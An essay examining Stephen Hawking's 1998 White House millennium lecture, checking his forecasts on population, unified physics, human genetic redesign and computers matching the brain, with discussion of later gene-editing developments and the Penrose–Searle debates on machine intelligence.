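# Stephen Hawking's 1998 White House lecture on computers and human complexity

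## The lecture of 6 March 1998 and its argument

On 6 March 1998 the British physicist Stephen Hawking gave a lecture at the White House titled "Imagination and Change: Science in the Next Millennium". He tried to predict what science might bring over the next thousand years. He expected the largest changes to come from the growing complexity of human DNA, which people would learn to redesign, and of computers, which he thought would come to match the human brain. The lecture is a mostly hopeful forecast, and about half of it is physics. It contains none of the warnings about artificial intelligence that Hawking gave between 2014 and his death in 2018, for which he is now better known.

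### The evening at the White House

Hawking was 56 and probably the most famous living scientist. He held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, once Isaac Newton's. He had worked mainly on the Big Bang and black holes, and had predicted that black holes would give off radiation and slowly evaporate. His book *A Brief History of Time* had sold 9 million copies, according to *Millennium Evening Guest Lecturer Stephen Hawking*, a short White House biography for the occasion. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, had left him almost completely paralysed. He spoke by picking words on a screen for a synthesiser to read aloud.

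The lecture was the second of the Millennium Evenings, a series of talks and performances that Bill and Hillary Clinton hosted to mark the approach of the year 2000. Hillary Clinton (1998), in *Remarks by the First Lady in Briefing on Millennium Project*, gave the theme as "honor the past, imagine the future". The historian Bernard Bailyn had opened the series in February with a lecture on the American past. Later evenings featured poets, jazz musicians and the writer Elie Wiesel. The eighth evening listed in the White House Millennium Council's *Millennium Evenings*, held in October 1999, returned to Hawking's two subjects, with the internet engineer Vinton Cerf and the geneticist Eric Lander discussing computing and the genome. Mike Smithson (2008), a Cambridge fundraiser at the time of Hawking's lecture, recalled in *My first-hand experience of the power of Hillary* that the university's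 New York director had arranged the event with the President, and that he himself had hoped it would bring the university closer to rich Americans.

Irwin Goodwin (1998), in *At White House, Stephen Hawking Enthralls Clintons and Guests*, reported for the magazine *Physics Today* that some 250 guests filled the East Room of the White House. Hillary Clinton told them that they included the largest gathering of physicists the building had ever held. The public could follow the lecture by satellite and over the internet, and also on cable television and the BBC, according to John Carlin's report for The Independent, *Big Bang for Bill Clinton*. Carlin wrote that Hawking spoke for 35 minutes, while Goodwin put it at 45. The shorter figure fits the recorded times better. The advance notice, *Millennium Evening at the White House*, gave a start of 7:30 pm, and the official record, Clinton (1998),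 *Remarks at the Second Millennium Evening at the White House*, has the President speaking after the lecture at 8:17. A 45-minute lecture would have left little time for the First Lady's welcome.

### Against a finished future

The official transcript of Hawking's lecture, in *Science in the Next Millennium*, begins with a clip from the television series *Star Trek* in which Hawking plays poker with Newton, Einstein and an android, and wins. He used the clip to introduce his point that nearly every picture of the future since H. G. Wells was "essentially static". The audience sees a society far ahead of its own in science and political organisation, but the upheavals that produced it are over before the story starts, and little remains to change.

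Hawking's first reason to doubt this was historical. Human knowledge and technology had never stood still in the ten thousand years since the last Ice Age, although the Dark Ages and the Black Death had set them back. He used world population as a rough gauge of technology, since it reflects how well people can feed themselves and stay alive. Population had grown exponentially for two hundred years, by the same percentage each year. Hawking gave the current rate as 1.9% a year and the doubling time as 40 years. Electricity consumption and the number of scientific articles were doubling at least as fast.

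Hawking's figures are approximate, since growth of 1.9% a year doubles a population in about 37 years rather than 40. The rate was also out of date, because world population growth had peaked in the 1960s and fallen to roughly 1.4% by 1998. The figures still support his point that such growth could not last. Hawking said that people would be standing shoulder to shoulder by the year 2600. Doubling every 40 years means fifteen doublings in six centuries, which would multiply the population about 33,000 times. Six billion people would become some 200 trillion, a little more than one for every square metre of land. At a full 1.9% a year, there would be more than three per square metre.

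He also said that electricity use would make the Earth glow red hot. For that to happen, electricity use would have to double about every 25 years. If it doubled every 40 years, the heat would still be less than half of what the Earth absorbs from the sun. He said that if new books were set side by side as they came out, the end of the line would move at 90 miles an hour, and that his own branch of theoretical physics would produce ten papers a second, with "no time to read them".

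Growth at that pace has to end, and Hawking asked how. The human race might wipe itself out, for instance in a nuclear war. He repeated what he called a sick joke, that aliens have not contacted us because civilisations destroy themselves when they reach our stage. He said he preferred another explanation but did not give it. He still saw "a very real danger" that people would kill everything on the planet now that they had the means. Short of that, they might sink into barbarity "like the opening scene of Terminator". Although the *Terminator* films are about machines that make war on humans, Hawking took only the ruined landscape from them and did not include computers among the dangers. He called himself an optimist and saw a good chance of avoiding both fates.

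Hawking then said that he had "some chance of being right" about the next hundred years, but that the rest of the millennium would be "wild speculation". Near the end of the lecture he added that not much of the growth in complexity would happen in the first hundred years. Together, these remarks suggest that most of what he said about redesigned humans and intelligent computers was speculative by his own standard.

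### The physics forecasts

Hawking granted that the static picture might be right in one respect, since knowledge of the basic laws of nature might one day be complete. The obstacle in 1998 was that the two great theories of twentieth-century physics, quantum mechanics and general relativity, were inconsistent with each other. Quantum mechanics, the theory of the very small, implies that empty space is full of particles moving in closed loops. No detector can register these particles directly, but they push two nearby metal plates together with a measurable force. Although there are infinitely many loops, the force can still be calculated, because one infinity can be subtracted from another to leave a finite answer. But in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, energy bends space and time, and the loops' infinite energy would curl the universe up to a point.

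The proposed remedy was supersymmetry, a theory in which every kind of particle has a partner. The partner's loops carry energy of the opposite sign, so the infinities tend to cancel. Smaller infinities remain, and physicists had spent twenty years looking for a theory that would remove them all.

Hawking thought the search would end because there is a smallest length to explore. Physicists had worked their way down to about a billionth of a billionth of a metre. The Planck length, below which he thought there was no more structure, is about a hundred million billion times smaller. An accelerator that could probe it would have to be larger than the solar system, so the final theory would rest largely on mathematical consistency, with some help from observations of the Big Bang. But smaller machines could look for the partner particles, and he expected CERN, the European particle physics laboratory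 near Geneva, to confirm supersymmetry "eventually". He was confident of a complete theory by the end of the twenty-first century and offered even odds that it would come within twenty years. He had also offered even odds on twenty years in 1980, and he admitted that the goal now seemed about as far away as it had then.

Neither forecast has come true so far. The twenty years ended on 6 March 2018 without a complete theory, eight days before Hawking died (New World Encyclopedia, *Stephen Hawking*), and physicists were still searching for one in September 2026 (Lea 2026, *Large Hadron Collider is still on the hunt for short-lived quantum black holes*). More than fifteen years of collisions at CERN have produced no conclusive evidence for supersymmetry (Jeanty and Lee 2026, *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures*), and another search reported in November also found none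 (CMS Collaboration 2026, *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states with two oppositely charged leptons*). The collider is now closed for an upgrade, with a restart planned for 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*).

### Why complexity has no final state

The rest of the argument does not depend on whether physicists find the final theory. A complete set of laws would describe how the parts of any system behave, but people could still keep combining those parts into new systems. The theory, in Hawking's words, "will place no limit on the complexity of systems that we can produce". He expected the most important developments of the millennium to be in the complexity of such systems, and he turned first to the most complex ones people have, their own bodies.

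DNA, the molecule that carries inheritance, is shaped like a spiral staircase. Its steps are made of four kinds of chemical unit, which Hawking called nucleic acids and referred to by their initials, A, C, G and T, because his synthesiser pronounced the full names badly. The order of these letters carries the instructions for building an organism. Hawking measured this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one letter out of four takes two such questions, so strictly a letter holds two bits, but Hawking wanted only a rough figure and counted about one bit per letter. By that measure, evolution had added complexity very slowly. He thought that people, who could now add it deliberately, would probably be able to redesign human DNA completely within a thousand years.

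For computers, Hawking relied on Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Hawking stated it as a doubling of speed and complexity every 18 months, far faster than any growth he described in the first part of the lecture. On his figures, population took 40 years to double once. In that time computers would double nearly 27 times and become about a hundred million times more complex. Hawking said that this growth could not go on indefinitely either, but would probably last until computers were about as complex as a human brain. He saw no reason why they should not then act intelligently, and if they did, they could presumably design computers more intelligent still.

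He said this without alarm. He came closest to treating computers as a problem just before this, when he said that the human race needed to grow more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". He gave keeping ahead as one reason for improving people, along with the demands of space travel and an increasingly complicated world. He did not say what would happen if people fell behind.

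### The questions

The White House's *Remarks by the President at Millennium Lecture Series* (1998) contains the full question-and-answer session. The organisers had given Hawking a few questions in advance because he needed so long to compose an answer. More than 300 e-mails also came in, at a rate of two a minute. His replies were about cosmology and himself. He told the astronomer Vera Rubin that the most exciting discovery of the next century would probably be one nobody expected, and he dismissed comparisons with Newton and Einstein as "media hype". Vice President Al Gore, writing from New Hampshire, asked about new evidence that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. Hawking said that the force this would require was very controversial and must be very small if it existed at all. An American astronaut sent greetings from the Russian space station Mir.

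Computers came up only in passing. Gore also asked how Hawking's cosmology supercomputer in Cambridge could help to test the new evidence, and Hawking replied that analysing data from future satellites would require such a machine. In his closing remarks, President Clinton wondered whether more sophisticated machines might let people communicate in ways that upset ordinary notions of time, and regretted that there was no time to explore the question. The moderator raised the redesign of human DNA, but put the question to Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health. Collins thought that using genetic engineering to wipe out a terrible disease would be consistent with people's moral obligations, provided it did no other harm. He was more troubled by using it to improve people, because someone would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and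 perhaps only some people would be able to get it. Hawking had said in the lecture that he was predicting human genetic engineering, not recommending it, and he added nothing after Collins spoke.

### The press

The passage on computers takes up nine sentences in a transcript of some 3,000 words, and reporters gave it little space. In The Independent, Carlin opened with planetary annihilation and the descent into barbarism, moved on to redesigned humans, and covered computers in one paragraph late in the article. He fairly summarized Moore's law and the comparison with the brain, but he wrote of "challenges" that computers would pose to the human brain, a word Hawking had not used of them, and left out the idea that intelligent computers might design better ones. Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998), which appeared the next day, mentioned artificial intelligence only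 to say that it would not be the only change.

Goodwin's report in *Physics Today* was the longest of the three. It covered population growth and the supercollider that Congress had cancelled, and it included several sentences on genetic engineering but nothing on computers. Hawking had said that he expected complexity to grow "both in the biological and electronic spheres"; Goodwin paraphrased this as biology and physics.

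The genetic forecast received more lasting attention. The library summary of the official video, *Imagination and change* (Hawking, 1998), singles out genetic engineering as the development that may change humans themselves. When Hawking repeated his views at a National Science Week lecture in Cambridge, The Irish Times again based its headline, *Redesigned humans `likely'*, on the genetic forecast.

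## Complexity in DNA and the redesign of humans

### Counting the bits

Hawking used a rough measure of complexity, one bit per DNA letter. He estimated that evolution added about one bit a century for roughly the first two billion years of life, or 20 million bits in total. He said the rate then rose gradually, reaching about one bit a year over the last few million years.

These rates do not fit Hawking's own measure. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, uses a human reference sequence of 3.09 billion letters. That is about three billion bits at one bit per letter, or about six billion at the correct two bits per letter. Life had about 3.5 billion years to accumulate them, and the slow start took two billion. Even if evolution had added a full bit in every remaining year, it would have added only 1.5 billion.

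Two years earlier, in *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) said that much of the human sequence was redundant or inactive, and put the useful information at about a hundred million bits. Evolution would have had to add one bit every 19 years on average to reach that figure from 20 million bits in a billion and a half years. This average lies between the two rates he gave at the White House. In the 1996 lecture he reached the rate of one bit a year by supposing that the useful information had changed by a few million bits in the several million years since humans evolved from apes. At the White House he kept this rate for useful information but defined complexity by the total number of letters.

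The total is a poor guide to complexity. Some lungfish and ferns have genomes more than ten times as long as the human one. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found 3.55 billion letters in a gorilla's genome, about 15% more than in a human's. A genome can grow longer through repetition alone. Satellite DNA, in which the same sequence recurs many times in a row, makes up 13% of the gorilla genome and only 5% of the Bornean orangutan's, which accounts for most of the difference in length between the two. A string of random letters would also have the same total as a working genome of the same length. DNA can store at most two bits per letter, and an organism may use very little of that capacity.

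### Checking the rates

In 1998 nobody could properly test Hawking's figure of one bit a year, because geneticists did not publish the chimpanzee genome until 2005. *What makes us human* reports 35 million single-letter differences between that genome and ours, or about 1.23% of the letters compared. Yoo and colleagues date the split between the two lineages to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. If half of the changes happened on the human side, human DNA has changed by about three letters a year, or six bits. Hawking's guess was quite good for one made without the data. But he meant to count only useful information, and most of these changes probably had no effect. If one in ten mattered, the rate would be a little over half a bit a year.

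The answer also depends on what counts as a difference. Insertions and deletions, where one species has a stretch of DNA that the other lacks, cover roughly another 90 million letters. A later comparison in *MUMmer4* included more of both genomes and put the difference at 1.93%. Treating any of these figures as growth in complexity is also a problem, because swapping one letter for another changes the information in a genome without adding to it. In 1996 Hawking had said that the information "changed", but at the White House he gave a rate of increase.

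He also said at the White House that human DNA had not changed significantly in ten thousand years. In 1996 he had made the stronger claim of "no detectable change", which is now clearly wrong. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants that had steadily become more or less common, beyond what migration and chance could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had almost certainly acted, and estimated that the real number was in the thousands. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease went from nearly absent to a frequency of about 20% in 4,000 years. Another, which protects people with two copies against HIV, rose from about 2% to 8% between 6,000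 and 2,000 years ago, presumably because it helped against some other infection.

Hawking's milder wording in 1998 is easier to defend. At one bit a year, ten thousand years would add 10,000 bits, only a ten-thousandth of the useful hundred million. But the ancient DNA suggests that a few bits in the right place can greatly affect skin colour or the chance of surviving a disease. The bit count therefore seems less useful, but this supports Hawking's forecast, since people could redesign themselves substantially without adding much information.

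### Self-designed evolution

The fullest version of that forecast is in *Life in the Universe*, where Hawking divided the history of life into phases. In the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, natural selection worked on random mutations. Language, and above all writing, then let people hand down information outside their genes. Hawking called the last ten thousand years the "external transmission phase" and insisted that it was also a form of evolution. He estimated that a paperback novel holds two million bits and that the useful information in human DNA would fill fifty Mills & Boon romances. A national library holds a hundred thousand times as much information as human DNA. New books in English added about a hundred billion bits a year. Hawking thought most of this was garbage, but the useful part still grew at least millions of times faster than the information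 in DNA.

People had to handle all this with brains and instincts that had hardly changed. No one could master more than a small corner of human knowledge. Hawking worried more about aggression, which had helped people's ancestors survive but could now destroy everyone in a nuclear war. He thought there was no time to wait for natural selection to make people cleverer and "better natured". Instead, people would enter a new phase, "self designed evolution", in which they changed their own DNA. Hawking used that phrase in this lecture but not in the one at the White House.

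Hawking expected people to begin by repairing defects in single genes, such as those behind cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy. Intelligence would be much harder to modify, because a large number of genes probably affect it, but he was sure that people would learn to change both intelligence and aggression during the twenty-first century. Governments would pass laws against such changes, but some people would be unable to resist the prospect of a better memory, resistance to disease or a longer life. Unimproved humans would not be able to compete, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant", while the improved ones kept redesigning themselves at an ever-increasing rate.

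Hawking thought it would be easier to send machines between stars than people, because the journeys take too long for beings with a human lifespan. The machines could land on a planet, mine it, build more machines and design their own successors. He regarded them as a new form of life that might eventually replace life based on DNA, just as DNA may have replaced something earlier. He gave no sign that he thought anyone should prevent this.

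The White House lecture is milder. Hawking still expected unimproved humans to cause "great social and political problems", but he did not say that they would die out, or that machines would replace anyone. He also gave a slower timetable, with little change in the first hundred years, and did not explain why. The faster timetable returned in the essays published after his death. Reisinger (2018), in *‘Self-Designed Evolution.’ Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, quoted him as sure that people would learn to modify intelligence and aggression "during this century". Reisinger took this to include making people more aggressive, whereas in 1996 Hawking had hoped that people would be made less aggressive.

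### Why he thought it would happen

At the White House, Hawking argued that the redesign of humans was coming. Evolution is a random walk through the genetic possibilities, but people would soon be able to choose their changes directly. He expected many people to want a ban. But he thought governments would allow genetic engineering in plants and animals for economic reasons, and then "someone is bound to try it on humans" unless a "totalitarian world order" stopped them. He was predicting redesign rather than recommending it, and thought it likely "whether we want it or not".

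Hawking's conclusion went further than his argument supports. He said that the human race and its DNA would grow more complex "quite rapidly", but one person designing one improved child would not cause that. Many improvements would not add complexity by his measure, because they would replace some letters of DNA without changing the number of letters.

Hawking (2001), in *The Universe in a Nutshell*, repeated this part of the lecture almost word for word and added two biological limits. The first was that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which he thought had limited human intelligence so far. He expected people to be growing babies outside the body within a hundred years, which would remove this limit. The birth canal may be less of an obstacle than he supposed, since most of the brain's growth comes after birth. The second limit was speed. He argued that the brain relies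 on slow-moving chemical messengers, so making it more complex would make it slower, and people could be "quick-witted or very intelligent, but not both". In fact, the chemicals cross only the tiny gaps between nerve cells, and electrical pulses cover the longer distances. But these pulses travel at little more than a hundred metres a second, so a larger brain would still be slower.

### What has happened since

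In 2018, twenty years after the lecture, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them immune to HIV. He targeted the gene whose protective variant spread in ancient Europe. This was germline editing, in which a change to an embryo, egg or sperm passes to later generations. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, write that He Jiankui worked outside national regulations and breached basic research ethics, including the requirement for informed consent. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case fits Hawking's forecast rather closely because He Jiankui aimed to give the children added resistance rather than repair a defect.

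Doctors have repaired genetic defects mainly through changes that patients do not pass on to their children. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), US regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, the leading gene-editing tool, for sickle cell disease in 2023. Doctors in Philadelphia later changed a single DNA letter in the liver cells of a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder. Muscular dystrophy, one of Hawking's two examples, has proved harder to treat. In 2022 a 27-year-old man being treated for it died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried the editing tool into his body.

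Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remains illegal in many countries. For about a decade, a rider that the US Congress attaches to its spending bills has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the practice. South Africa is still deciding its policy. Its health research ethics council withdrew a section on germline editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a wider consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

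Several American companies hope that the law will change. Two that launched in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. A third, Preventive, was still pursuing edited babies in May 2026, as Piquard reported in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026). Origin Genomics, which a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics had set up, was also pursuing them. In September it was testing its technique on cells in New York, as Stein reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

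Tools for editing human DNA are improving. Moran reported in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that researchers at Columbia University have edited human embryos with base editing, which changes a letter of DNA without cutting both strands and so avoids the chromosome damage that older methods cause. The result is still difficult to check because an editor may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. An embryo may therefore pass the test even though some of its cells were not edited.

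Editing the traits that interested Hawking most is much further off. Height, which is easier to measure than intelligence, depends on at least 12,000 places in the genome, and Visscher and colleagues estimate that a variant typically changes height by a millimetre or less. Adding five centimetres would take fifty edits or more. Nobody can yet make hundreds of precise edits in an embryo at once. In most cases, researchers also do not know which DNA letter causes an effect and which is merely inherited with it. Even a correct edit could do harm, because a variant often affects several traits and may protect against one disease while raising the risk of another.

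Still, Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants may become possible in about thirty years. In their model, changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, if those variants are causal. If they are right about the timing, the first edits of complex traits would come well within the century Hawking allowed in 1996, though intelligence could take much longer than disease. It is too early to call either of his timetables wrong.

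### Whether bans can hold

Bans have so far worked better than Hawking expected, and without a totalitarian world order. Human cloning is an encouraging precedent. Scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep a year before his lecture, many countries banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. A ban can work without deterring every scientist, because a clinic that sold edited babies would need doctors, investors and customers, most of whom have something to lose. Medical demand is also small, because parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples for whom testing would not work.

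But Hawking's prediction needed only one exception in a thousand years, and the first came after twenty. A ban in one country does not apply in others, and *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* repeats a warning from a US expert committee that "regulatory havens" could attract both clinics and patients. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Governments may also have reasons to allow germline editing. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured its use for intelligence, and they suggest that countries might permit such uses for fear of being outcompeted. Medical demand is weak, but some people want germline editing for enhancement. At a meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that enhancement was the only good reason for it, and said that nearly everyone in the room wanted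 "a smarter baby".

I think Hawking was right that someone would try, and probably right that bans will not stop every later attempt.

That is a weaker claim than the one he made about the human race as a whole. Editing an embryo requires in vitro fertilisation, which accounted for 2.6% of US births in 2023, and a drastic change in 1% of a population moves the average by only a hundredth of that change. A ban that some people evaded could therefore keep the species much as it is. It would do less to prevent the social problems Hawking foresaw. In the model by Visscher and colleagues, inequality in disease risk rises when a small part of the population has edited genomes, and falls only once more than half the population has them.

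## Whether computers could match the human brain

Hawking based his case for intelligent computers on Moore's law and two comparisons. He said that computers in 1998 were fast but simpler than an earthworm's brain, and that since complicated chemistry can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits could make computers behave intelligently. He spent only a sentence or two on each part of the argument, and his conclusion has held up better than some of his reasoning.

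### The earthworm

Hawking said that the computers of the day were "less complex than the brain of an earthworm", but he gave no unit for the comparison. Measuring in bits, as he had for DNA, would not have supported his claim. A typical home computer of 1998 had a hard disk of about four gigabytes, or 32 billion bits, roughly ten times what he would have counted in the human genome.

Component counts also weigh against Hawking's comparison of computers with an earthworm's brain. Nobody has fully mapped an earthworm's nervous system, so the best stand-in is *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Biologists have counted all of its 302 neurons, or nerve cells, and about 7,000 connections between them. Intel's Pentium II, a common processor in 1998, had 7.5 million transistors, or about 25,000 for each of the roundworm's neurons and 1,000 for each connection. An earthworm's brain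 is bigger, with perhaps 10,000 neurons, but the chip still had 750 transistors for each one.

Hawking's best defence is that a neuron does far more than a transistor, which is only a switch. A neuron combines signals that arrive from many other cells at different times, and its response changes with experience. To imitate one, a digital chip has to multiply and add, and a circuit that multiplies two numbers takes thousands of transistors. By this count, a Pentium II would match a few thousand neurons at most, fewer than an earthworm has. But a chip can reuse the same circuit millions of times a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times. The result of the comparison therefore depends on how much weight one gives to speed.

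Hawking added that earthworms were "not noted for their intellectual powers". Charles Darwin, however, concluded that they had some intelligence after watching how they chose and turned leaves to plug their burrows. They were the subject of his last book, and Weir, in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, singles out its treatment of their inner lives.

### From worm to human by Moore's law

Hawking did not say when computers would match the human brain, but his figures imply a date of about 2040, if computers were level with the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1998. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 285 million times as many as the roundworm. Growing by that factor takes 28 doublings, or 42 years at 18 months each.

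The date when computers would match the human brain does not depend much on the starting point. If computers began a thousand times below the roundworm, they would need ten more doublings, adding only 15 years. If they began level with an earthworm of 10,000 neurons, they would match the brain in about 2033. The doubling time matters more. Moore settled on two years in 1975, and at that rate the 28 doublings would take until 2054.

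All these dates fall well within a century, but Hawking expected little of the growth in complexity to happen that soon. For computers not to match the human brain until 2098, they would have had to start about 400 billion times below the roundworm's level, or Moore's law would have had to slow to one doubling every three and a half years. Hawking may have expected such a slowdown, thought that intelligence would arrive long after the hardware, or never done the calculation.

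Other forecasters of the time had estimated when computers might match the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Drawing on work in robot vision, he estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take a hundred trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), argued that machines might well surpass human intelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century.

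Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. In 2022 a graphics card for video games, priced at $1,599, could perform about 80 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that appeared the same year, has 80 billion transistors, nearly as many as the brain has neurons. From the Pentium II to the H100, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 21 or 22 months, partly because the H100 is much larger. Hawking's version was wrong about speed. Single processors stopped getting much faster in about 2005 because they ran too hot, and chipmakers have since relied mainly on running many processors side by side. They now also join several pieces of silicon into one chip as transistors become harder to shrink.

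It is harder to say whether such a chip matches a brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith described several methods of estimating the brain's computing power. One starts with the 100 trillion to a thousand trillion connections between neurons. A signal crosses each connection about once a second or less, and a computer might need between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect. The result is between ten trillion and a hundred thousand trillion operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a thousand trillion would be enough. A supercomputer first reached that speed in 2008, and a single H100 can do about as much with low-precision numbers. But if the chemistry inside each neuron matters more than Carlsmith assumed, the true figure could be far higher.

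So the hardware probably arrived earlier than Hawking's figures implied. He was right not to claim that hardware would be enough, because the supercomputer of 2008 was no more intelligent than the machines before it.

### Chemistry and circuits

The comparison between chemistry and circuits rests on substrate independence, the view that intelligence depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Roger Penrose, Hawking's friend and former collaborator, rejects this view but explained its appeal. Penrose (1990) wrote that if someone exchanged all the particles in a person's body for matching particles from the bricks of their house, nothing would have happened. The person differs from the house in the pattern of their particles, and a pattern can move from one material to another, as a file moves from a disk to a computer's memory. With the right software, any general-purpose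 computer can also imitate any other, so the hardware seems not to matter.

Hawking put the point in terms of complexity, but complexity alone does not produce intelligence. A liver has very complicated chemistry and is not intelligent. Wiring up 80 billion transistors at random would produce an equally complicated circuit that did nothing useful. Circuits also need the right organisation, and Hawking did not say who would find it or how.

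Penrose's objection is more radical, since he thinks that no computer could have the right organisation. He relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any fixed set of axioms and rules that is free of contradictions and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Roughly, it says "these rules cannot prove this statement", and anyone who trusts the rules can see that it is true. Because a computer follows fixed rules, Penrose concluded that mathematicians can see truths that a computer with their abilities could not, and that their thinking is not computation.

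His most approachable example is Reuben Goodstein's theorem about sequences of numbers. Each sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts one, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts one, and so on. Starting from 4, the numbers run 4, 27, 26, 42, 41, 61, 60, 84, and keep growing until they have more than 121 million digits. Yet they eventually fall to zero, as does every other sequence of this kind. Ordinary mathematical induction, the method taught in school, cannot prove this, but people can understand why it is true. They do so with a stronger form of induction, which a computer can also be given.

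If brains do something that computers cannot, some of the physics in them must be impossible to compute. Penrose looked for this physics in the unfinished theory that would join quantum mechanics to gravity, and suggested that it acts in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Few specialists agreed with him. The physicist Brian Josephson reviewed Penrose's work in *On being 'dead-alive'* (Times Higher Education, 1997) and reported that people who model the mind widely agreed that the argument from Gödel's theorem was misconceived. Josephson thought it ruled out only a program that could answer every mathematical question correctly, which people cannot do either.

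The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more detailed reply in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He accepted for the sake of argument that human mathematical reasoning is sound (never leads to a false conclusion), but argued that people could be running a sound program without being able to tell that it was sound. Penrose had answered that they would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid. But a program that imitated a whole brain might be a vast network of simulated neurons rather than a list of axioms, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was sound.

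Chalmers took a second argument by Penrose more seriously. Suppose I know that I am a particular program and that my reasoning is sound. Then I know that the program is sound, and that it stays sound when the knowledge of what I am is added to it. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement for this enlarged program is true. But I am now the enlarged program, which cannot prove that statement. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that I am a program.

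Chalmers showed that the contradiction arises even without that idea. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, I would be wrong. So if I am sound, I do not believe it, which makes it true. If I am certain that I am sound, I can follow this reasoning and conclude that the sentence is true, so I believe it after all. Being certain of one's own soundness leads to this contradiction for any reasoner, whether or not it is a computer. People may be sound, but they cannot be completely sure of it, and Penrose's argument fails without that certainty.

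### Hawking's reply to Penrose

Hawking had first mentioned the earthworm in his own reply to Penrose, one of three commentaries on lectures Penrose gave in 1995, published as *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997) and in Spanish as *Lo grande lo pequeno y la mente humana* (2024). Hawking disliked people, especially theoretical physicists, talking about consciousness, because nobody can measure it from outside. If a little green man turned up on the doorstep, there would be no way to tell whether he was conscious or just a robot. Hawking preferred to talk about intelligence, which can be measured from outside, and he saw no reason why a computer could not simulate it.

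Hawking admitted that computers could not yet simulate human intelligence. Penrose had shown this with a chess problem that people found easy but the program Deep Thought got wrong. But Penrose had also accepted that there was no sharp line between human and animal intelligence, so Hawking thought it was enough to consider an earthworm. He had no doubt that a computer could simulate an earthworm's brain, and he considered Gödel's theorem irrelevant because earthworms do not do arithmetic. Natural selection then led from worm brains to human ones by favouring animals that escaped their enemies and reproduced. It did not select for mathematics, which people do slowly and with difficulty using an intelligence that evolved for survival.

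Penrose replied that this was his point too. He said that evolution had selected a general ability to understand, which people could later apply to mathematics, and that no computer could have this ability. He did not know whether earthworms had it, but he was sure that elephants, dogs and squirrels did. So for Hawking's argument to fail, something that no computer can imitate must have appeared somewhere between the worm and the squirrel, though Penrose did not say where.

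In his debate with Penrose, Hawking said a computer could certainly simulate an earthworm. In the White House lecture, he said computers had not yet caught up with one. The two claims are compatible, and the first explains why he was so confident that computers could go on to match humans. If nothing beyond computation separates a worm from a human, more computation should be enough to get from one to the other.

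In May 1997, ten months before Hawking's lecture, Deep Thought's successor Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Plotnitsky (1997) noted in *Penrose's Triangles* that the match came after Penrose's lectures. Hawking did not mention it, and still said that computers "show no sign of intelligence". Plotnitsky also raised the rarely discussed possibility that machines might do even the most complex tasks better than humans without thinking at all.

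### Acting intelligently and understanding

The philosopher John Searle would have called that possibility likely. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a locked room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following English instructions for handling the characters. His answers might be perfect, but he would not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it does nothing more than he would. Unlike Penrose, he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, but he denied that the simulation would have a mind. In The New York Review of Books he compared consciousness to growth, the secretion of bile and digestion, which a computer can model without digesting anything.

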